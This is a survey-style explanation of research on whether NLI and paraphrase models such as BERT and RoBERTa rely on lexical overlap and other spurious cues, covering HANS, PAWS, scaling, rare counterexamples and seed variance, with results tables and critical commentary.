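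For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then filled each template with words 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so that "The judge paid the actor" is as plausible as "The actor paid the judge". They used only verbs that appear in the grammatical patterns the test needs at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

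HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but most readers would assume not. Researchers count a model's "contradiction" and "neutral" predictions as non-entailment. A model that picks one of its three labels at random gets a third of the entailments and two thirds of the non-entailments right, which averages 50%.

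BERT-base scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it labelled 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs correctly in each of the three parts, but only 16% of the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It was always wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators"). Three older models without BERT's pretraining did even worse on most parts.

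The pairs are harder for people than MultiNLI's, but people make different mistakes. Crowd workers were right on 76% of a sample and linguists on 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were not simply following the heuristics. (These are the 95 workers who passed some easy control questions, and another 105 failed.)

BERT-base scored 100% on all six parts of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the same templates to its MultiNLI training data. Some of this was template learning. When they left entailed passives out of the added pairs, BERT got none of the entailed passives in HANS right, presumably because it had learned from the other pairs that a passive premise means non-entailment. Still, its low scores after training on MultiNLI alone are not due to a lack of capacity.

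### Accuracy from 4 million to 355 million parameters

Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders on MultiNLI with two training programs. One came from Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library, and they wrote the other themselves. These are the average accuracies:

| Encoder | Parameters | MultiNLI, library | HANS, library | MultiNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
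| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.5% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6% | 51.0% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
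| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1% | 66.6% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.1% | 70.6% | 85.5% | 70.5% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, a nearly tenfold increase in parameters raises accuracy on MultiNLI by 13 to 15 points but leaves accuracy near 50% on HANS, where the pairs have high overlap. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that size helps on HANS only past a threshold. That threshold varies with the program used. Accuracy on HANS starts to rise between BERT-base and BERT-large with the library's program, and between BERT-medium and BERT-base with their own.

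ALBERT also suggests that the threshold should not be read as a parameter count. This variant of BERT uses the same weights in every layer, so ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but as many layers as BERT-base. It scores 67% to 69% on HANS, compared with 51% to 52% for BERT-mini. Depth, width or the quality of pretraining may therefore matter more than the number of stored weights. Bhargava and colleagues write that the large version of every family generalizes consistently better than the base version, but the evidence for ALBERT is thin because ALBERT-large leads by only 1.3 points with their own program, and the standard deviations between runs are about two points.

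The choice of training program changed BERT-base's accuracy by 15 points on HANS but by only 0.3 points on MultiNLI. The HANS difference is almost as large as the 18-point gain from BERT-base to BERT-large with the library's program, and larger than the nine-point gain with Bhargava and colleagues' own program. They suspect that batch size explains why their program's results varied more between runs, but they don't identify what raised the average. Other papers had reported anything from 50.0% to 62.5% for BERT-base on HANS, so comparing a small model from one paper with a large model from another could suggest an effect of size where there is none.

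Two further experiments suggest that the benefit of size depends on how a model is fine-tuned. In the first, Bhargava and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only small added modules called adapters. On HANS, RoBERTa-large still outperformed RoBERTa-base (75.9% against 57.2%), and BERT-large outperformed BERT-base (57.2% against 51.0%). But all four models did worse on HANS than after ordinary fine-tuning, although their MultiNLI accuracy differed by no more than about a point. In the second experiment, one copy of BERT read the premise and another read the hypothesis, so the model couldn't compare the sentences word by word. BERT-base and BERT-large both scored 51% to 53% on HANS in this setup. Most of these figures come from single runs.

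### What the heuristic gap measures

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, used only the 10,000 lexical overlap pairs in HANS. They fine-tuned each encoder six times with Hugging Face's program, varying the seed and the learning rate, and reported the median. Their main score was the heuristic gap, which here is the difference in accuracy between entailed and non-entailed pairs. The table shows their results after one and six epochs and adds the average of the two accuracies.

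| Encoder | Entailed / non-entailed, 1 epoch | Gap | Average | Entailed / non-entailed, 6 epochs | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.9 / 0.2 | 99.7 | 50 | 97.6 / 2.7 | 94.9 | 50 |
| BERT-mini | 95.1 / 3.8 | 91.3 | 49 | 63.7 / 35.3 | 28.4 | 50 |
| BERT-medium | 84.6 / 13.4 | 71.2 | 49 | 70.8 / 33.7 | 37.1 | 52 |
| BERT-base | 97.3 / 3.6 | 93.7 | 50 | 62.0 / 43.5 | 18.5 | 53 |
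| BERT-large | 91.1 / 27.6 | 63.5 | 59 | 82.6 / 68.0 | 14.6 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 / 9.7 | 89.7 | 55 | 98.0 / 76.8 | 21.2 | 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 / 81.4 | 18.4 | 91 | 99.6 / 92.4 | 4.2 | 96 |

(The accuracies for RoBERTa-large after six epochs imply a gap of 7.2, not 4.2. The changes in the gap that the paper lists for BERT-mini and BERT-medium also don't match their rows, so some of their figures may be swapped.)

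After one epoch, the gap is 30 points smaller for BERT-large than for BERT-base, and 71 points smaller for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base. Training for five more epochs shrinks it for every encoder. Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less likely to adopt the overlap heuristic and that longer training leads models to abandon it. They found similar trends in reading comprehension and paraphrase detection.

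But a small gap doesn't mean that a model understands the sentences. Let *a* be the accuracy on entailed pairs and *b* the accuracy on non-entailed pairs. Half of the pairs are entailed, so the share *e* of all pairs that the model labels as entailment is

$$e = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad a - b = 2e - 1$$

The gap depends only on how often the model predicts "entailment". It is 100 points for a model that always predicts "entailment", and zero for both a model that labels every example correctly and one that picks each label with equal probability.

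Between the first and sixth epochs, BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, while its average accuracy rose by about two points. Its accuracy on entailed pairs dropped from 97.3% to 62.0%, and after six epochs it still answered "entailment" for 56.5% of the non-entailed pairs. It had largely stopped following the overlap rule without learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The same is true of BERT-mini, whose gap fell from 91 to 28 points while its accuracy stayed at about 50%.

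The gap may still be a fair measure of whether a model follows the rule, which is what Bandel and colleagues wanted to know. We need the average accuracy to tell whether a larger model has something better to use instead of the rule. By that measure, size still has an effect, but only for the larger models. After six epochs, the four BERT models up to BERT-base score between 50% and 53%, and BERT-large scores 75%. These scores agree well with the results Bhargava and colleagues got from the same library. RoBERTa-base is much smaller than BERT-large but scores 87%, so the pretraining recipe matters at least as much as size.

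Bandel and colleagues say that RoBERTa-large has practically solved the lexical overlap part of HANS. The other two parts, subsequence and constituent, seem harder. RoBERTa-large scores 96% on lexical overlap, but Bhargava and colleagues found that it scores only 80% to 82% on all of HANS. Its accuracy on the subsequence and constituent pairs would then be about 72% to 75%. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different training runs.

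### Why ordinary test scores barely show the difference

MultiNLI accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the overlap pairs. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large is 1.9 points better than RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI's development set but 36 points better on the overlap pairs. Training BERT-large for five more epochs raises its accuracy by 0.9 points on the development set and 16 points on the overlap pairs.

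The reason is that pairs like those in HANS are very rare in MultiNLI. Of its 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the overlap rule and 261 that break it. The rule therefore applies to 0.6% of pairs and gives the right label for 89% of those. If the development set has the same proportions, a model that got every exception wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Improvement on the exceptions would barely change the score, so a researcher who stops training when development accuracy levels off may stop before the model improves on them.

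Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found the same combination of scores with BERT-base in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. They fine-tuned it with ten different seeds and got 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS. The model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 89 points between its accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

Much larger models can also learn the overlap rule if their training data supports it strongly enough. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 decoder, which has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. They then trained it further on machine-written pairs, selected so that the hypothesis used only words from the premise in every entailment and in no other pair. The model's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero during this further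 training. They tested only one model size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller model's accuracy would have fallen sooner.

### Whether the gains carry over to other cues

Better results on HANS don't establish that larger encoders rely less on the hypothesis alone. HANS tests whether word overlap misleads a model, and a model has to compare the premise with the hypothesis to notice overlap. A model could stop being misled by overlap and still answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "never". In the premise-swapping test of Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large responded less to a changed premise than their base versions did, although they do much better on HANS. This is a reason to doubt that larger encoders rely less on the hypothesis.

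Exceptions to the overlap rule are also about 25 times rarer in the training data than exceptions to the negation cue. They make up 0.07% of MultiNLI's training pairs, while 1.7% of training pairs in the worst-group benchmark are entailed or neutral despite containing one of the four negation words. If larger models do better on HANS because they learn more from a handful of exceptions, size should help less with negation, where the training data contains thousands. The results fit this, at least for BERT. Going from BERT-base to BERT-large adds 18 points on HANS with the library's training program but only 4.5 points of worst-group accuracy on negation.

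A model might even overcome the overlap rule by adopting a negation cue. Of the 261 exceptions in MultiNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could handle these by assuming that such a negation always means contradiction. HANS wouldn't reveal this, because none of its templates is built around a negation.

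HANS doesn't cover every effect of overlap, either. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) found that NLI models are strongly biased towards non-entailment when the sentences share few words. HANS can't test for this because all its pairs have complete overlap. Methods that reduced the usual overlap bias generally did little to reduce this reverse bias. Bhargava and colleagues took training pairs that were hard for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and misspelled 30% of the content words, which reduces the visible overlap. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailments and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, so both models had shifted in the opposite direction, towards "entailment". Misspelled hard pairs may not behave like ordinary pairs with low overlap, but the result shows that even RoBERTa-base, which gets 73% to 78% on HANS, can default to one label when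 it is uncertain.

*UNMASK* provides the best evidence that models that do better on HANS also rely less on other cues. It tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which scored 52.4% and 74.5% on HANS, averaged over three seeds. It also used a language model to edit sentence pairs, removing a surface pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. Of ten patterns, including several kinds of overlap and negation in the hypothesis, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The three that only BERT relied on are all associated with contradiction. However, the edits often removed several patterns at once, so they may overstate the effect of any single one.

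RoBERTa-base did not have this advantage in detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, three points below BERT-base's. The two encoders are nearly the same size, so the differences between them mostly reflect RoBERTa's pretraining.

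## Learning from rare counterexamples

RoBERTa-large labels most of HANS correctly after training on MultiNLI alone, even though MultiNLI contains hardly any pairs like those in HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) argues that pretrained models do better because they learn more from the few training pairs that go against the overlap cue, known as counterexamples or minority examples, and not because they extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data.

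Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs among MultiNLI's 393,000 in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, and Zhang and Pavlick later found 241 (172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs). The counts may differ because the researchers split sentences into words differently. By any of these counts, such pairs make up less than 0.2% of the data.

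### Five encoders trained for 20 epochs

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI for 20 epochs with five seeds and kept the version that did best on ordinary development data. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation on HANS in brackets.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% (0.2) |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% (3.4) |
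| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% (0.6) |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% (0.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% (1.6) |

BERT-base models with and without pretraining were trained on the same 727 counterexamples, but the one without pretraining stayed at chance on HANS. This shows that pretraining matters but not why, because the model without pretraining was also much worse on ordinary pairs.

About 85% of the 727 pairs are of the lexical overlap type, leaving only about 110 for the subsequence and constituent types together. In HANS, BERT-base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences, and RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%. Both models did best on the type with the most counterexamples in the training data, as the explanation predicts, but the other two types may also simply be harder.

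### Removing the counterexamples

To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the training data. They ranked MultiNLI's contradiction and neutral pairs by overlap, the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then deleted the pairs with the highest overlap, a few more each time, and fine-tuned the models on the rest. For comparison, they deleted the same number of pairs at random.

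Random deletion left accuracy on HANS unchanged, while deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. After the largest deletion, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. The paper describes this point as "6.4% counterexamples removed", but the plot shows deletions as a percentage of the training data rather than of the counterexamples. The 6.4% is therefore about 25,000 pairs, or almost a tenth of all contradiction and neutral pairs.

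That is about 35 times as many as the 727 pairs with complete overlap. The models must therefore also have been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap, so a few hundred examples do not account for all of the gain on HANS. The deletions also raised the share of entailments in the data, but only from 33% to about 36%, which is unlikely to explain a drop to chance.

RoBERTa-large, the largest model, was slightly more robust than the others as Tu and colleagues deleted more counterexamples. They plot this difference but do not give a number for it. A larger model may manage with fewer counterexamples, but this experiment gives no evidence that it can do without them.

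A smaller deletion in another experiment had a clearer effect. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on several datasets at once, with a shared encoder and a separate classifier for each dataset. This raised its accuracy on PAWS, a test of paraphrase detection, from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they deleted 228 counterexamples from the 364,000 pairs in the paraphrase training data, accuracy fell to 38.2%, whereas deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. This is better evidence that a few hundred examples can matter, although it comes from a single model size.

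### Why size helps less with paraphrases

In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training data here is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of questions from the website Quora. Two questions made of the same words are almost always paraphrases there, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". PAWS tests whether a model relies on this. One of its pairs is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". The accuracies that Tu and colleagues report are:

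| Model | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 83.0% | 40.6% (1.9) |
| BERT-base | 90.8% | 36.1% (0.8) |
| BERT-large | 91.3% | 40.1% (1.8) |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.5% | 42.6% (1.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.0% | 39.5% (4.8) |

Bandel and colleagues report that only 28% of the 677 PAWS test pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score 28% and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 72%. All five models score much closer to 28%, and neither pretraining nor size reliably moves their scores away from it.

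Tu and colleagues explain this with the same mechanism. QQP contains 247 counterexamples by their count, but they suspect the pattern in PAWS takes more examples to learn. They fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 pairs from PAWS and, separately, the same number from HANS. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full set. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar, and accuracy fell as length and complexity increased.

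The learning curves exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a model trained on HANS can score 100% by learning its templates, whereas the PAWS pairs vary more in wording and were checked by people. QQP's label quality may also matter. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, point out that some of the labels are wrong. If many are, 247 unusual pairs are hard for a model to distinguish from labeling mistakes.

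Bandel and colleagues measured the heuristic gap on PAWS as accuracy on paraphrases minus accuracy on non-paraphrases. They also tested ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot words that another model has replaced.

| Encoder | Paraphrases / non-paraphrases, 1 epoch | Gap | Paraphrases / non-paraphrases, 6 epochs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 93.7 / 9.3 | 84.4 | 90.1 / 21.9 | 68.2 |
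| RoBERTa-large | 95.0 / 19.0 | 76.0 | 94.8 / 23.9 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 93.2 / 6.2 | 87.0 | 91.6 / 10.6 | 81.0 |
| ELECTRA-base | 89.3 / 17.5 | 71.8 | 89.5 / 35.1 | 54.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 98.4 / 23.9 | 74.5 | 93.7 / 42.0 | 51.7 |

For paraphrase identification, this table doesn't support their claim that larger models do consistently better across tasks. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large's gap is no smaller than RoBERTa-base's, and after one epoch ELECTRA-large's is slightly bigger than ELECTRA-base's. This is partly because RoBERTa-large is more accurate on both kinds of pair, and its gains on paraphrases widen the gap. Still, after six epochs it leads on non-paraphrases by only two points, or about ten pairs. Even ELECTRA-large, the best of these models, gets only 56.6% of PAWS right.

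### Why rare examples take longer to learn

Tu and colleagues also found that during fine-tuning, BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model's loss on contradiction and neutral pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Its accuracy on similar pairs in the development set levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for the whole development set.

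A simplified calculation shows why exceptions come last. Let *p* be the probability of entailment that the model gives a pair, and let *y* be 1 if the pair is an entailment and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss, the pair pushes the model's score *z* for entailment by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y$$

Suppose that the model can only see whether the overlap is complete, so it gives every such pair the same *p*. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 2,158 of these pairs are entailments and 261 are not. The pushes cancel out when

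$$p = \frac{2158}{2158 + 261} \approx 0.89$$

At this point, each exception produces a gradient about eight times as large as each ordinary pair does, but there are only about an eighth as many exceptions, so the two groups roughly cancel out. The loss on these pairs can fall further only if the model learns to tell the two groups apart using something else, such as who did what to whom. It has to learn this from a few hundred examples that it sees once per epoch. A pretrained model probably learns it sooner because it already represents word order and grammar.

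Min and colleagues (2025) followed earlier work and fine-tuned for three epochs for their main results. In the appendix, they also report that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than 10 epochs significantly improved its HANS results in all their settings.

### Whether the ability comes from pretraining

Larger models might learn better from rare examples because they have more capacity during fine-tuning, or because pretraining has already made them better at handling unusual text. Bandel and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested it without fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written in June 2022, after the models were trained. They used three sizes of GPT-2 to score how likely each sentence was, averaged the scores, and called the top 20% of sentences probable and the bottom 20% improbable.

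They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa models predict the words in each group. For a sentence of *n* words, a model predicts each word *w*<sub>i</sub> with that word hidden and the rest visible. The perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{the other words})\right)$$

Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign and the division by *n*, but its results only make sense with them.)

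| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

Going from base to large lowers perplexity on probable sentences by 4% for BERT and 8% for RoBERTa, and on improbable sentences by 15% and 33%. Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger pretrained models are already better at generalizing to unusual cases, and speculate that this helps them learn from exceptions to the overlap rule.

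The evidence for this is weak. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale, because perplexity on probable sentences is already close to its minimum. If we compare log perplexity, the loss that the models minimize in pretraining, the improvements on probable and improbable sentences are about 5% and 7% for BERT and 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The advantage on improbable sentences remains, but is much smaller.

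Better prediction of improbable sentences also doesn't go along with higher accuracy on the overlap pairs. Between BERT-tiny and BERT-base, perplexity on improbable sentences falls from 75.6 to 11.2, while accuracy on the overlap pairs in HANS stays between 50% and 53%. RoBERTa-base has higher perplexity on improbable sentences than BERT-base but does far better on HANS, though their perplexities aren't directly comparable because the two families split words differently. A sentence may be improbable because it contains an obscure name, whereas "The doctor paid the actor" isn't obviously improbable and is a counterexample because of its relation to the premise.

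A more direct test would be to fine-tune models of several sizes on the same data with different numbers of counterexamples. The removal experiment comes closest, and RoBERTa-large had only a slight advantage there.

### Examples that models forget

Tu and colleagues had to know the cue to find its counterexamples. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require this. They call a training example forgettable if a model labels it correctly at some point in training and wrongly later, or never learns it. They used small models to find these examples, mainly one that averages the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order. After five epochs on MultiNLI, this model had 63,390 forgettable examples.

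Forgettable examples tend to go against the cues. In MultiNLI as a whole, average overlap is higher for entailments than for other pairs (0.33 against 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). Among the forgettable examples, it is lower for entailments (0.26 against 0.30). The pattern for negation also reverses. At least one of six negation words, such as "not" and "never", appears in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs in the full data, but in 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other pairs among the forgettable examples.

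Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MultiNLI for three epochs, then on only the forgettable examples for three more at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Using the same number of random examples in the second stage raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%. BERT-large scored 70.6% on HANS with ordinary training, so extra training on counterexamples improved accuracy there about as much as tripling the number of parameters.

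Some of this gain was recalibration. Before the extra training, BERT-base could already distinguish entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs fairly well if the researchers accepted "entailment" only at a very high probability. The extra training moved the best threshold to 0.5. The counterexamples also don't work well as the only training data. BERT-base scored 49.6% on MultiNLI when trained only on its own 17,748 forgettable examples, compared with 74.7% when trained on the same number of random examples.

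The same method also allows a comparison of model sizes on two other tasks. In FEVER, a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, but it can score well from the claim alone, much as a hypothesis-only classifier does in NLI. The FEVER-Symmetric test set is designed to counter this. The "after" columns show accuracy after training on the forgettable examples.

| Model | PAWS, before | PAWS, after | FEVER-Symmetric, before | FEVER-Symmetric, after |
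|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.5% | 48.8% | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| BERT-large | 36.0% | 54.4% | 59.7% | 67.8% |
| XLNet-base | 37.1% | 55.2% | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| XLNet-large | 48.4% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 75.3% |

Before the extra training, size made little difference for BERT on either test, but XLNet-large beat XLNet-base by 11 points on PAWS. The larger model's lead grew after the extra training in three of the four comparisons, which fits the idea that larger models learn more from counterexamples once they see enough of them. But even XLNet-large's 65.2% on PAWS is lower than the 72% a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

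### Hypothesis-only and negation cues

Exceptions to the negation and hypothesis-only cues are much more common in MultiNLI than exceptions to the overlap rule. A hypothesis-only classifier gets at most about 62% of test pairs right, so roughly four pairs in ten go against the cues it has learned. Longer training and greater model size should therefore affect reliance on these cues less than reliance on overlap.

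Long training clearly improves HANS results, but Sagawa and colleagues found that training BERT-base until it fitted nearly all of MultiNLI left its worst-group accuracy on negation at about 66%. So a shortage of counterexamples can't explain the remaining errors on negation.

Models may instead rely on a cue because it is usually right. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to choose among five diagnoses from a written case. Some training cases included a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. The model still followed the cue even though it had seen plenty of counterexamples in training, where 30% of the suggestions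 were wrong.

A model also can't handle negation or overlap by ignoring them, because both affect meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tested the effect of removing information about a cue from a model's representation. For overlap, accuracy dropped significantly on the counterexamples, the pairs that removal might be expected to help. For negation, task accuracy held up longer, then fell suddenly. Counterexamples therefore have to teach a model when "not" changes the answer, which is harder than learning to disregard the word.

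Learning from counterexamples to one cue may not help a model with another. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' extra training improved results on HANS, but not on MultiNLI's hard subset, Adversarial NLI or the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. Results on the hard subset improved, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when they collected the forgettable examples from a model that sees just the hypothesis.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) suggests that size alone doesn't stop models from relying on cues in MultiNLI either. It tested eight large language models and some fine-tuned encoders on pairs with the nouns removed. Systems of all sizes that answered directly kept much more of their performance on MultiNLI than on Adversarial NLI. The only exception was a model that reasons before answering. The large models showed the same pattern on 368 newly written pairs, which suggests that it doesn't come only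 from remembering MultiNLI from pretraining. Removing nouns still leaves much of the premise, so the test doesn't isolate hypothesis-only cues.

### When there are no counterexamples

If no training example contradicts a cue, a model can reach the same low training loss by following the cue or by doing the task properly. What it learns then depends on which is easier to learn.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 200 examples that included no counterexamples. Each example had two numbers and an answer, such as 3 and 7 with the answer 5. The intended rule was to add 2 to the first number, but subtracting 2 from the second gave the same answer in every training example. On test questions where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, the model used the intended rule 65.3% of the time and the other 34.7%. Stating the rule in words could replace the missing counterexamples, but only with a special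 training method. The researchers trained the model to give the right answer after a statement of the correct rule, and not to give it after a statement of the wrong one. The model then followed the intended rule on at least 96% of test questions, even though the test questions didn't include the statement. Putting the correct statement in front of each training example was much less effective.

Zhang and Pavlick came closest to running a removal experiment at this scale. They trained Llama 2 on machine-written pairs selected to contain no counterexamples, and it got much worse at non-entailed overlap pairs. Training on an unselected sample of machine-written pairs had a much milder and less consistent effect on HANS. In the pool they sampled from, about 8% of the pairs with complete overlap were counterexamples, compared with about 10% in MultiNLI. The difference between the two results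 supports Tu and colleagues, although the selected data was more extreme than anything in their experiment because every entailment in it had complete overlap.

Training on counterexamples to some cues may still help a model with cues it wasn't trained on. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested this on two models that take both images and text, with 7 and 11 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on increasing shares of examples in which a cue misleads models, then tested them on types of cue they hadn't been trained on. Accuracy on the unseen types rose, which suggests that models can extrapolate to some extent when the training data covers many kinds of cue. But accuracy on ordinary examples fell, so the models may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer.

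*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* varied the size of its Llama models and the share of counterexamples, though not on NLI. A spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answer, was planted in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Going from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy on some tasks and left it the same or raised it on others. The paper suggests that larger models may be more robust overall but calls the evidence inconclusive. Even at 90%, one training example in ten lacks the pattern. That is at least fifty times the share of exceptions to the overlap rule in MultiNLI, so the paper doesn't test whether models can learn from examples that rare.

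## One hundred fine-tuned copies of the same BERT

Because MultiNLI contains so few counterexamples to the overlap rule, two models of the same size can learn different rules from it. McCoy, Min and Linzen measured how often this happens by fine-tuning BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). Every run started from the same pretrained weights and lasted three epochs, with only the random seed changed.

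On MultiNLI's development set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS, every copy got at least 93% of the entailed pairs right in each of the three parts. The copies differed on the non-entailed pairs, where the heuristics give the wrong answer:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
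|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
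| – conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| – passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all | | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

No copy did well on the passives. They are the only type of lexical overlap pair in which the hypothesis keeps the premise's content words in the same order ("student", "stopped", "doctor"). The better copies may therefore have learned to notice a change in word order rather than who did what to whom. The low scores on the subsequence pairs, which also keep the order, fit this explanation. But it can't fully explain the results, because some copies got up to 70% right on one type of constituent pair that keeps the order too, with premises such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors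 recommended the doctor".

### Why the data leaves the choice of rule open

Fine-tuning can be pictured as a walk downhill on a loss surface, where each point is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the training loss. A model that follows the overlap rule has almost the same loss as one that reads the sentences properly, because so few training pairs break the rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the surface has many low points that are equally attractive to a network with few built-in preferences, so small differences at the start decide which one a run reaches. Most of the copies still leaned towards the overlap rule, since on average they got only 28% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. McCoy and colleagues propose using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

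*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same problem in several areas, including medical prediction. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Among models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data, performance on one stress test often had little correlation with performance on another. A copy of BERT that handles overlap well may therefore be no better than the others with negation.

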